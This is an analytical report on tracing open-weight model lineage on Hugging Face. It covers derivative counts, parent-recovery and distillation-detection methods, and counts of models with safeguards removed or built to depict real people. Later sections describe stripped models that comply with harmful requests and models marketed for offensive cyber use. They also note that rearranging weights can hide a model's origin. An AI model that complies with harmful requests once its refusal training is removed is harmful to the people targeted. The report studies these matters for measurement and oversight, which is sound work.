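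Another possibility is that Alibaba counts indirect descendants and Hugging Face does not. The third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's report is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, many of them Qwen models. When someone fine-tunes one of these Qwen copies, the declared parent is Unsloth's copy, whose own parent is the Qwen model. Unsloth's separate place in the ranking suggests that Hugging Face credits only the declared parent.

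Tracing every model to its root would therefore raise Qwen's total, but probably not to 300,000. Unsloth ranks below Google, so it has fewer than 82,506 derivatives. Even if all of them came from Qwen, the combined total would be below 234,000.

Qwen gained between 180 and 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or 38,000 to 45,000 over the period, more than a quarter of all its derivatives. Hugging Face interprets the steady rate as evidence that developers now use Qwen by default, since bursts of interest after each release would produce peaks. Steady automated conversion could also contribute to the steady rate.

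Whether a total should include conversions depends on what it is meant to measure. GGUF versions help show how far Qwen has spread to personal computers, but they are weak evidence that developers are building on the model, because making one takes no new training.

### Qwen's share of new derivatives

*The ATOM Report* avoids much of this problem by excluding conversions. By this count, Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and has since fallen to 11 per cent.

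The date Qwen took the lead is less clear. The report states that Qwen was the leading base model as early as June 2024, but it also attributes that month's figures mostly to spam. It then describes Meta as ahead in the second half of 2024. Qwen's later lead is clearer, since it had at least 40 per cent of new derivatives throughout the period from May 2025 to March 2026.

Interconnects explains that the minimum of more than five downloads is meant to select meaningful fine-tunes. This minimum is low, because a script could meet it by requesting a model's configuration file six times. The counts for recent months will rise as newer models pass the minimum.

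A monthly share changes faster than a cumulative one. Qwen has 52 per cent of the derivatives that Hugging Face credits to Qwen, Google and Meta, but about 77 per cent of the new derivatives of Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma models in the ATOM figures for February 2026. The gap is partly due to the many Llama derivatives from earlier years, which count only in the cumulative figure. Another reason is that *The ATOM Report* covers only language models, while Google's total on Hugging Face probably includes many derivatives of older models such as BERT.

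China's share of new derivatives rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. Europe's fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent. Qwen alone had 69 per cent, so all other Chinese developers together had about 1 per cent.

### Accounts that repackage models

Many users get models from intermediaries, which are accounts that convert or adapt other developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* names three large ones: lmstudio-community; mlx-community, which converts models to run on Apple computers; and comfy, which prepares image and video generators for the program ComfyUI. Together they accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025.

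Demand for intermediaries' work has grown as models have become larger. Among the popular models the study examined, quantized versions accounted for 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2024 and 12.2 per cent in 2025. Someone with a laptop may be unable to run a large model until an intermediary publishes a smaller version. The study compares intermediaries to cloud providers because they influence which models ordinary users can run.

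An analyst who wants to exclude repackaged copies should keep quantized versions in the graph and leave them out only when counting. If they were removed from the graph, fine-tunes of those versions would lose their link to the original developer.

Some repackaged repositories also combine parts from several developers. The popular repository flux_text_encoders contains the components that process prompts for the FLUX image generator. OpenAI and Google trained these components, so crediting every download to the developer of FLUX would be wrong.

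### Derivatives as a measure of influence

A large number of fine-tunes shows that many people chose a model as a starting point. Their models inherit its weights, so they may also inherit its strengths and flaws. The count does not show whether anyone uses the fine-tuned models, and a student's first experiment counts as much as a model that thousands of companies run.

Usage can give a very different picture of influence than derivative counts do. DeepSeek had the largest share of text processed through OpenRouter in January 2026, but Qwen accounted for nearly all new derivatives of Chinese models in February. DeepSeek's main models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so few people can afford to fine-tune them, while Qwen offers many sizes that need much less hardware.

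Family trees also omit private derivatives. Hugging Face notes that the American startup Thinking Machines based every model option in Tinker, its fine-tuning service, on open weights. A model that a customer trains there appears in a family tree only if the customer publishes it on the hub and names its parent.

### South Korean models built on Qwen

Rockbridge Network Korea, a South Korean think tank, used derivative models to study South Korea's dependence on Chinese base models. It examined 7,939 language models from 1,993 South Korean accounts on Hugging Face, according to *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중* (이, 2026). Of the 1,845 models those accounts published between January and August 2026, 49.3 per cent were derived from Chinese base models.

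| Year | Share of new South Korean derivatives with a Chinese base |
|---|---:|
| 2023 | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 7.2% |
| 2025 | 22.0% |
| January to August 2026 | 49.3% |

*Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that American models were the base for 79.5 per cent of new Korean models in 2023 and 35.9 per cent in 2026, when South Korea's own models were the base for 14.9 per cent. In Moon's count, Qwen was the base for 864 models, LG's Exaone, the most popular domestic base, for 171, and DeepSeek for 19.

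China's share is lower than the 70 per cent in *The ATOM Report*, but that report lists no South Korean developers. Leaving out domestic models raises China's share in the South Korean study to 58 per cent. The remaining difference could reflect the minimum number of downloads, the longer period or a real difference between South Korea and the rest of the world.

These figures describe what developers publish, and other evidence in the study suggests much less use of Chinese AI elsewhere. No Chinese service was among South Korea's ten most-used chatbot apps in July 2026, and the study found no mention of Chinese models in the public code of 36 major companies. The headline of Lee (2026), *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, is misleading because the study counted uploaded models, not services. An industry official quoted in the article links Qwen's growth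 to "lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work".

The study also surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies. When asked why they did not use Chinese models, 80.2 per cent cited data leaks and 67.7 per cent cited unclear handling of personal data. Probably only 96 companies answered this question, because the percentages match 77 and 65 out of 96, while no whole number out of 102 gives 80.2 per cent. That would suggest that very few of the 102 use Chinese models. Public code and a small survey can still miss commercial use, and one official told Moon that their organisation relies mainly on Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic.

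The same industry official worries that sanctions or a sudden change of licence could disrupt companies that depend on Chinese models. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, found that licences for certain open-weight models from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax already do not permit use in South Korea. Few of the models in the study are likely to be affected, since only about 27 of the 1,845 have a Chinese base other than Qwen or DeepSeek. A similar restriction on future Qwen models would matter far more.

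A model can also borrow only some of its components from another model. South Korea has spent about 200 billion won ($151 million) on a programme to develop domestic alternatives to foreign models. Earlier in 2026, the programme eliminated Naver Cloud for using components from Qwen, according to Moon. A tag that names a parent for the whole model is poorly suited to recording a borrowed component.

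### American models built on Chinese ones

Most of the large American releases of 2026 have Chinese base models, but these releases add little to a derivative count because few organisations can train or run a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Each release counts as one model, the same as a hobbyist's adapter, even if many companies rely on it.

These models count as American when classified by headquarters, but a family tree places them under a Chinese developer. The tree records the same kind of link whether the American company fine-tuned the model for an afternoon or continued training it for months on its own data, so it does not show how much the company changed. To judge how much the finished model still depends on the Chinese one, an analyst would need to know what additional training was done and have test results comparing the two models.

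## Finding the parent of a model that declares none

A family tree built from tags leaves out every derivative whose uploader did not name a parent. An analyst can often find the missing parent by comparing the models' weights or, if only an online service is available, their outputs. Neither approach works well for distillation, which passes on abilities without copying weights.

### How many parent tags are missing or false

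*Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that in early 2025 Hugging Face held more than 1.5 million models but had labels for only about 400,000 parent-child links. Even if each link belonged to a different model, more than 70 per cent of models declared no parent. Some of these needed no label because their developers had trained them from scratch, so the exact share with a missing label is unknown.

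Records are incomplete even for popular models. MobileNet, an image-recognition model, had over 70 million monthly downloads but only five documented fine-tunes. Other tags point to models that are no longer on the hub. Of the 33,870 models that the study identified as the starting points of families, 1,612 had disappeared. These included the original repository of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which 3,038 models still listed as their parent.

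Missing links can greatly reduce the credit a developer receives. Half of the models with known children had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their family trees also include only the links that uploaders logged.

Neither study measures how many existing tags are false. Upload dates offer a small clue, since a model can't descend from one that did not yet exist. In about 1,100 of the documented links (0.27 per cent), the child's date is earlier than the parent's. Some of these tags may still be correct, because a developer can upload a model long after sharing it elsewhere. This check also misses false tags with plausible dates, so the number of false tags could be higher or lower than 1,100.

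### Why related models have similar weights

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. If two models start with different random weights, the trained weight in a given position in one has no particular relationship to the weight in the same position in the other, even if the models have the same structure and training data. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the child's weights stay close to the parent's.

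Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, turned this into a method called MoTHer. It takes only the models' weights and a label for each model's stage of training. For two models u and v with L layers, the distance is the average difference between corresponding layers:

distance(u, v) = (‖u₁ − v₁‖ + … + ‖u_L − v_L‖) / L.

Each term is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between weights. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a 0.99 correlation with the number of parent-child steps between two models.

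For models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, the method can use a more precise measure of distance, the rank of the difference between two models' weights. If an uploader merges a rank-16 adapter into its base model, each weight matrix in the result differs from the base's by a matrix of rank at most 16, while two siblings made this way can differ by a matrix of rank up to 32. Using the ordinary distance instead on a group of such models reduced accuracy from 100 to 78 per cent.

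Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, MoTHer measures how many extreme values the weights contain, using a statistic called kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²,

where w is a weight and μ is the layer's mean. Eight weights made up of four −1s and four 1s have a kurtosis of 1. If six are 0 and the others are −3 and 3, it is 4. The researchers found that this score, added up over the layers, rises during broad initial training and falls during specialised fine-tuning. Between a base model and its fine-tune, the one with the higher score is therefore probably the parent. The rule reverses if the later training was also broad, which is why the method needs to know the stage of training.

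### Building a tree from three models

Suppose three models, A, B and C, have no tags. The distance is 2 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4.5 between A and C. Their kurtosis scores are 9, 8 and 7, respectively, and all three are at the fine-tuning stage.

MoTHer looks for the tree with the lowest total cost. Each link costs the distance between its two models, plus a penalty if it runs from a lower-scoring model to a higher-scoring one. The method sets the penalty in proportion to the average distance, but here it is 1 for simplicity. Three models can form nine different trees, and these are the four cheapest:

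| Possible tree | Distances | Penalties | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A is the parent of B, and B of C | 2 + 3 | 0 | 5 |
| B is the parent of A and C | 2 + 3 | 1 | 6 |
| A is the parent of B and C | 2 + 4.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| C is the parent of B, and B of A | 3 + 2 | 2 | 7 |

The method chooses the first tree. If B's score were 10 instead of 8, the first tree's total would be 6 and the second's 5, so the method would choose the second tree and make B the parent of both other models, even though the distances hadn't changed. If C were 60 away from both A and B, an earlier step that groups similar models would have set it aside as unrelated.

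The researchers tested MoTHer on over 500 models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves from public image-recognition models. A link counted as correct only if both the parent and the direction were right. Accuracy was 94 per cent for a group of 105 fully fine-tuned models and between 96 and 100 per cent for two groups of the same size that used low-rank adaptation. It was 83 per cent for a group that mixed the two techniques and 79 per cent for a family five generations deep.

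The method ran in seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor. Some kinds of compression reduced its accuracy only slightly. Setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero lowered it by 4 per cent, and quantizing half of the models lowered it by less than 1 per cent. But the method gives each model only one parent, so it cannot place merges correctly.

### The atlas of Hugging Face

MoTHer does much worse on models that users have uploaded to the hub. In the atlas study, Horwitz and colleagues tested it on three real model families, alongside a new method designed for the hub's untidy contents and a simple baseline that assigns every model to the parent with the most known children.

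| Family | Simple guess | MoTHer | Atlas method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.0% | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.0% | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 36.8% | 50.5% | 85.1% |

The atlas method uses each model's weights and upload date, along with any parents the model already declares. It works from the oldest model to the newest, choosing a parent for each model that declares none. In 99.73 per cent of documented links, the parent has the earlier date, so the method uses dates instead of kurtosis to decide which of two related models is the parent. In the three-model example, if the upload dates were January for A, March for B and May for C, C's closest earlier relative would be B.

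A quantized version of a model has almost the same weights as the original, so a later fine-tune is about equally close to both. But 99.41 per cent of documented quantized models have no children, so the method excludes them as possible parents. Without this rule, accuracy on the Llama family would fall from 80.4 to 36.6 per cent. The method also excludes exact copies.

The closest earlier model is not always the parent. If a developer fine-tunes one base model ten times with slightly different settings, the ten siblings may be closer to each other than to their parent. Versions saved during a single training run instead form a chain, each descending from the one before.

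To tell these patterns apart, the method looks at a model's five nearest neighbours. If the neighbours closest in weights also tend to be the closest in time, it treats them as a chain and picks the nearest earlier model. Otherwise it picks the oldest neighbour, which is more likely to be the common parent.

Comparing every pair of models quickly requires a lot of computation, since a thousand models form about 500,000 pairs and 1.5 million form more than a trillion. The researchers reduced the work about a hundredfold, with little loss of accuracy, by comparing only 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model. They could then reconstruct graphs of thousands of models in seconds. An analyst still has to obtain the weights, and the hub's files took up more than 17 petabytes (17 million gigabytes) in early 2025.

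The researchers measured accuracy on hundreds of models, not the whole hub. To limit downloading, they kept at most three childless models per parent, which removed many of the simple one-step derivatives that make up most real families. They also used the hub's tags as the correct answers, so if a model's tag was false, finding its true parent counted as an error.

The method may be more reliable for crediting downloads to the original developer than these scores imply. The researchers tested each family separately, so even when the method chose the wrong parent, that parent was in the right family. An analyst counting the models descended from Qwen2.5-0.5B needs to know only the family. The exact parent matters more for tracing a flaw that an intermediate model introduced.

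Dates also have weaknesses. Repositories from before March 2022 share a single date, so the method can't tell which came first. If a developer deletes a parent and somebody uploads it again, the new copy has a later date than its children.

Merged models are the largest gap. If someone averages two siblings that are 4 apart, the result is 2 from each, so a search for the single closest parent misses half its ancestry. Merging software usually writes the parents' names into the model card. The atlas method relies on this record and cannot recognise an undocumented merge from the weights. *modelDNA* (2026) tries to break a merge down into its sources using a sample of its weights.

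### Testing whether two models are related

A small distance between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how close unrelated models can be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with statistical tests that compare the weights of two models. The tests calculate a p-value, the probability that the models would be at least this similar if they had started training from separate random weights.

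The first test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the small components that make up each layer. This order is arbitrary, because a developer could rearrange the units along with their connections and the model would give the same answers. The third unit in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble the third unit in an unrelated model than to resemble any other unit in it. Fine-tuning keeps the units in place, so the third units of related models still resemble each other.

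For each layer, the test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. It measures this with Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_h²) / [h(h² − 1)],

where h is the number of units and d is how far each unit's partner is from the same position. With five units whose partners are in positions 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.9. Five units could fall into perfect order by chance once in 120 attempts. Real layers have thousands, so even a moderate correlation would be extremely unlikely in unrelated models.

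The test then combines the layers' p-values, p₁ to p_L, into one statistic, −2(ln p₁ + … + ln p_L). If the models are unrelated, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Two layers with p-values of 0.01 each give a combined p-value of about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same structure as the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which form 210 pairs. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own training. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

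Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this test by rearranging the model's internals without changing its answers. A second test, which is much harder to defeat, pairs up the two models' units twice, using two sets of weights that must keep their units in the same order for the model to work, and checks whether the pairings agree. A simple rearrangement changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. The test also detected the relationship after the researchers replaced a layer and retrained it from scratch, for each of a model's 32 layers in turn.

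The second test also works on models with different structures and can locate the parts they share. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had probably kept. This evidence would be useful in disputes over borrowed components, such as the one that led to Naver Cloud's removal from South Korea's programme.

Unlike the first test, the second has no mathematical guarantee that its results are true p-values, although they behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The researchers also compared two models they had trained on the same data from different random numbers. At four points in training, the second test gave values from 0.027 to 0.809. A common threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly flagged the lowest as a sign of relatedness. Related models usually give values smaller by dozens of orders of magnitude, so an analyst can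 set a far stricter threshold and still miss few of them. A strict threshold matters in a large search, because a threshold of 0.01 would wrongly flag about 10,000 of a million unrelated models.

These tests can check a declared parent as well as search for a missing one. If a model and its supposed parent appear unrelated, the tag is probably false. But the tests cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling. In the three-model example, all three pairs would give tiny p-values, and the analyst would still need distances and dates to work out which model descended from which. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) aims to draw a finer distinction between models that share a base and those that merely belong to the same series, by comparing broad patterns in the weights.

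### Tests that use only a model's outputs

If a company offers a fine-tuned model only through its own service, outsiders can't compare the model's weights with those of a possible parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to the fine-tuned model, the possible parent and several control models that are not ancestors of the fine-tuned model.

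The tester gives all the models the same short, random prompts and records the first token of each answer. The prompts have no obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete a famous quotation correctly. The tester then calculates how often the suspect model's first token matches the possible parent's and each control's.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480, a difference of 0.14 in agreement rate. If the true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.022. The observed difference is more than six times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the suspect had agreed with the possible parent on only 500 prompts, the difference would be less than one standard error, and the test would provide no evidence of descent.

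The possible parent must beat every control by a significant margin. The researchers also tightened the threshold for each comparison to keep the chance of any false positive across all of them below 5 per cent. This limit covers only random variation in the prompts, not errors from a poor choice of controls.

The study used two collections with over 600 models between them, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. The test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it identified as derivatives really were. Because 5 to 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong, the test is accurate enough for choosing which models to investigate, but not to support a legal accusation on its own.

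Zhu and colleagues had found output comparisons unreliable. By their measure, CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the independently trained first Llama did. This is compatible with Nikolić and colleagues' finding. Fine-tuning for programming may have made CodeLlama less similar to every general model, and their test would only measure whether CodeLlama is closer to Llama 2 than to the controls.

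Each prompt needs only a one-token reply, so testing a single suspect is cheap, although some services charge heavily or limit requests. The researchers could use fewer prompts by choosing those on which the known models disagree most, but the test would then lose its statistical guarantee. Output tests are impractical for a whole hub. Horwitz and colleagues rejected them for the atlas because they would have had to run millions of models.

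The test can miss a derivative that has been heavily retrained, because its answers may differ too much from its parent's. It can also wrongly link unrelated models trained on similar data, such as two medical models, because their answers may often agree. If the controls are too different from the possible parent, ordinary similarity can look like evidence of descent. The researchers did not test whether the method works when someone deliberately alters a model's answers to avoid detection.

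Later work tries to reduce these errors. *Stemma* (2026) sets up a harder test with models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen models with similar structures and training but different origins. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises tests that rely on rough thresholds or simply pick the most similar candidate, and proposes a test with formal guarantees.

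A developer can get stronger evidence about its own models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests that use the developer's training data, which outsiders rarely have. The tests require either a large amount of text from the suspected model or the training of additional models.

### Why distillation is hard to trace

A student inherits no weights from its teacher, so a weight comparison would link DeepSeek's Llama-based student to Llama but not to its teacher, R1. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student and teacher as independent if they started from different random numbers. The atlas does not represent distillation.

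This limits what anyone outside the companies can verify in a dispute between the United States and China. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters wrote in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). That defence concerns whether distillation is acceptable and does not establish what each company did.

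The provider of a closed model can search its logs for suspicious accounts. Millions of systematic requests would suggest that someone was collecting training data, but an investigator would have to examine the suspected student model to prove that it learned from the answers.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, tested whether a suspect model was distilled from a given teacher. They trained some comparison models on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. The test measures how well the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning and checks which group it resembles. In a small trial with a single Qwen teacher and Llama students, it detected every distilled model at a threshold that should wrongly flag 2 per cent of independent ones. The test requires the teacher's reasoning text, which the provider of a closed model may keep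 private.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds that the problem is easier when an earlier version of the same model is available, because the investigator can then check whether a particular teacher influenced the changes between the two versions. Developers of open-weight models often publish successive versions, so this comparison may be possible for some of the accused companies. But possible teachers may have learned from each other, which makes the original source hard to identify.

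A provider can also prepare evidence by watermarking its model's answers with a statistical pattern in word choice that readers do not notice. In *TextSeal* (2026), student models trained on watermarked text picked up the pattern, and the strongest version of the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The watermark did not noticeably reduce what the student models learned.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a pattern that appears only in the teacher's answers on a chosen subject, here school mathematics. Each student learned from 1,000 of those answers. When 50 of the 1,000 were about mathematics, the student reproduced the pattern in 57 of 100 test questions, well above the 22 needed for detection. It never reproduced the pattern when none were about mathematics. A provider would therefore need to guess which subjects a competitor will copy, and cannot use a planted pattern to detect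 distillation from before it introduced the pattern.

When a developer declares distillation, as DeepSeek did, an analyst can still include it in a family tree but should record it as a separate kind of link. Otherwise, recursive attribution would credit the same downloads to both R1 and Llama.

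## Counting modified models with safeguards removed

An analyst who knows a model's parent still does not know whether the two behave alike. Developers of open-weight chat models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or malware. Anyone with the weights can undo this training, so a developer's safety tests describe only the original model. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, with its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

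Counts of models with safeguards removed show how often people make these models and how easily others can get them. Researchers find the models by searching for telltale words, following links between models, and testing a sample.

### Searching names, tags and descriptions

Many uploaders label models with safeguards removed as "uncensored" or "abliterated", the latter after a common removal method. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 such terms in names, tags and model cards, and kept only models that generate text. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with a total of 43.1 million downloads. For comparison, the unmodified model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million.

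Five accounts received 60.6 per cent of those downloads. The paper's abstract gives the figure as over 60 per cent for the "top 5%" of providers, which must be a mistake, because 5 per cent would be 65 accounts and the top 20 alone received 85.8 per cent. In January 2026 the same journal published a two-page notice on the paper (Sokhansanj, 2026), which is worth checking before quoting the paper's figures.

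A keyword search includes some models that don't belong. Sokhansanj's terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", but a model tuned for interactive fiction may refuse as often as the model it was built from, and a model card that uses "unlock" to describe new abilities may have nothing to do with safeguards. The search also misses any altered model with a plain name and an empty card.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs tried to remove the false matches. It searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. This gave 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30.3 per cent. The firm did not measure how often GPT-5 was wrong or test any of the models for refusals.

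The 12,360 repositories that remained were of four kinds:

| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---:|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

The starting figure for how often someone removed a model's safeguards is 3,471. The number of repositories that offer such a model is 12,182, excluding datasets. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 2.67 million repositories that *Learning From the Best* counted at the end of February 2026.

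Originals had about 2.4 compressed copies each on average, but one account raised that figure. Its 192 originals had roughly 1,800 copies, and the remaining originals had about 1.9 each.

### Following links between models and datasets

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for models that lack safeguards but whose descriptions do not mention it. They built a graph of 17,104 language models and the datasets used to train them. From 1,218 models and 89 datasets already known to lack safeguards, a program inferred the status of the rest using their connections in the graph. For example, if a model's card lists a training set of harmful answers, the model probably complies with harmful requests even if the card does not include the word "uncensored".

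The program labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed every one, so the share of wrong labels is unlikely to exceed about 3.5 per cent, or about 400 models. They sampled only models the program had flagged, so this test does not measure how many uncensored models it missed.

This total is broader than the keyword counts because Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with more than 19 million downloads. It is a common starting point for ordinary fine-tuning, so including its downloads in a total for "models with safeguards removed" would be misleading.

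Links can also mislead in individual cases. If a developer trains an uncensored model to refuse again, someone judging it by its family tree would still expect it to comply. The method can miss models whose cards name neither a parent nor any training data.

### Testing for refusals

Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied, at least partly, with 80.0 per cent of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. GPT-5 judged the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7 per cent of the time about whether the model had complied. The weakest of the other AI judges agreed only 68.3 per cent of the time, so a careless choice of judge could change the result considerably.

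The 80 per cent is a share of prompts, so it does not mean that 80 per cent of the 8,608 repositories had lost their safeguards. The 20 models were also not a random sample, because Sokhansanj chose models that appeared to be modified and favoured large, recent ones from different families.

Unmodified models also vary in how often they comply. One of DeepSeek's small distilled models complied with 39 per cent of the prompts without further modification, so a fair test compares each derivative with its own parent.

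Results also depend on the choice of prompts. Sokhansanj included requests that conflict with Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A model that writes the poem has complied with an "unsafe" request, although few people outside China would call the poem harmful. Refusal tests are also a poor measure of competence, since a model can agree to write malware but produce code that doesn't work.

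### Correcting a keyword count

Suppose a search finds 1,000 models. An analyst picks 100 of them at random, tests them, and finds that 80 comply with harmful requests. The best estimate is that about 800 of the 1,000 qualify. The standard error of the proportion is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

so a 95 per cent range is roughly 720 to 880.

The analyst then tests the parents of the 80 derivatives and finds that ten of the 80 have parents that comply just as readily. Those ten lack safeguards, but nobody removed any from them, so the estimate for models with safeguards removed falls to about 700.

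An unknown number of altered models contain none of the keywords. To estimate that number, the analyst has to test models that the search did not find. Suppose there are 100,000 of these, and two in a random sample of 500 qualify. That suggests 400 more, but with only two cases the 95 per cent range runs from about 50 to 1,400. Altered models without the keywords then add much more uncertainty to the count than false matches do, and narrowing the range would take thousands more tests.

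### Why the published totals do not form a trend

Journalists have published two more counts. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, reports over 6,000 models listed as "abliterated" in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models with any of three labels in July.

| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Total |
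|---|---|---|---:|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models inferred to lack safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models matching 18 keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models and datasets, after sorting by AI | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed under one label | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

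The figures in the table differ mainly because each source counted different things, so they don't show that the number fell by almost half in a year. A tenfold rise in one label also overstates growth if uploaders have switched from "uncensored" to "abliterated".

Measuring a trend requires using the same method throughout. In 10a Labs' data, uploaders published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when a new tool had automated the work. This is good evidence that production rose, although an AI classifier that relies on descriptions may more easily find models made with a well-known tool.

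### Models that imitate real people

For image models, the usual concern is instead an adapter that adds the ability to depict a particular person, often without that person's consent. Civitai, a hub for image models that launched in November 2022, hosted many of these adapters.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 and found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads in total. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, while one account had uploaded 975. Some models depicted people who were not widely known, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

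The researchers then manually labelled 15,349 versions of the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX. They judged from names and descriptions that about 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face 197. The study left out rarely downloaded models, so these counts are minimums.

For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they had to infer a model's purpose from its labels. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy" and 0.2 per cent had "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The low share tagged "nude" is therefore weak evidence that few people used the models to make sexual images.

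The study's download totals for the two hubs cannot be added together because the Civitai figures are lifetime totals and the Hugging Face figures are monthly.

### How removals and rules change the count

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had copied many of the models first, and over 5,000 were soon on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". An analyst repeating the "Celebrity" search would have seen supply collapse even though these copies were still available.

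A keyword search would not have found these copies. Wagner and Cetinic (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025) had recorded each deleted file's hash, and the reporter used their data to find the copies. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. Matches are very reliable, but changing even one byte of a file changes its hash, so the method finds only exact copies of files whose hashes were recorded before deletion.

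Hugging Face's rules on such models are open to interpretation. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people represented, and conclude that models of real people probably violate it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids them. By August 2026, the policy also required uploaders to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), which records changes to the document.

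The policy prohibits models designed to generate malicious code or gain unauthorised access, but it does not ban every model without safeguards. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that a similar model from the same account was still available under a less explicit name, as were other developers' models marketed for attacks. The company did not explain the difference. In July 2025 it had also removed only some of the models that reporters had flagged, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

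Enforcement based on how uploaders describe their models encourages them to change the descriptions. GitHub, the code-sharing site, also considers how a project is marketed when it applies its rules on AI tools. If uploaders drop the words that indicate a model's safeguards have been removed, a keyword count will fall even though the same models are still online.

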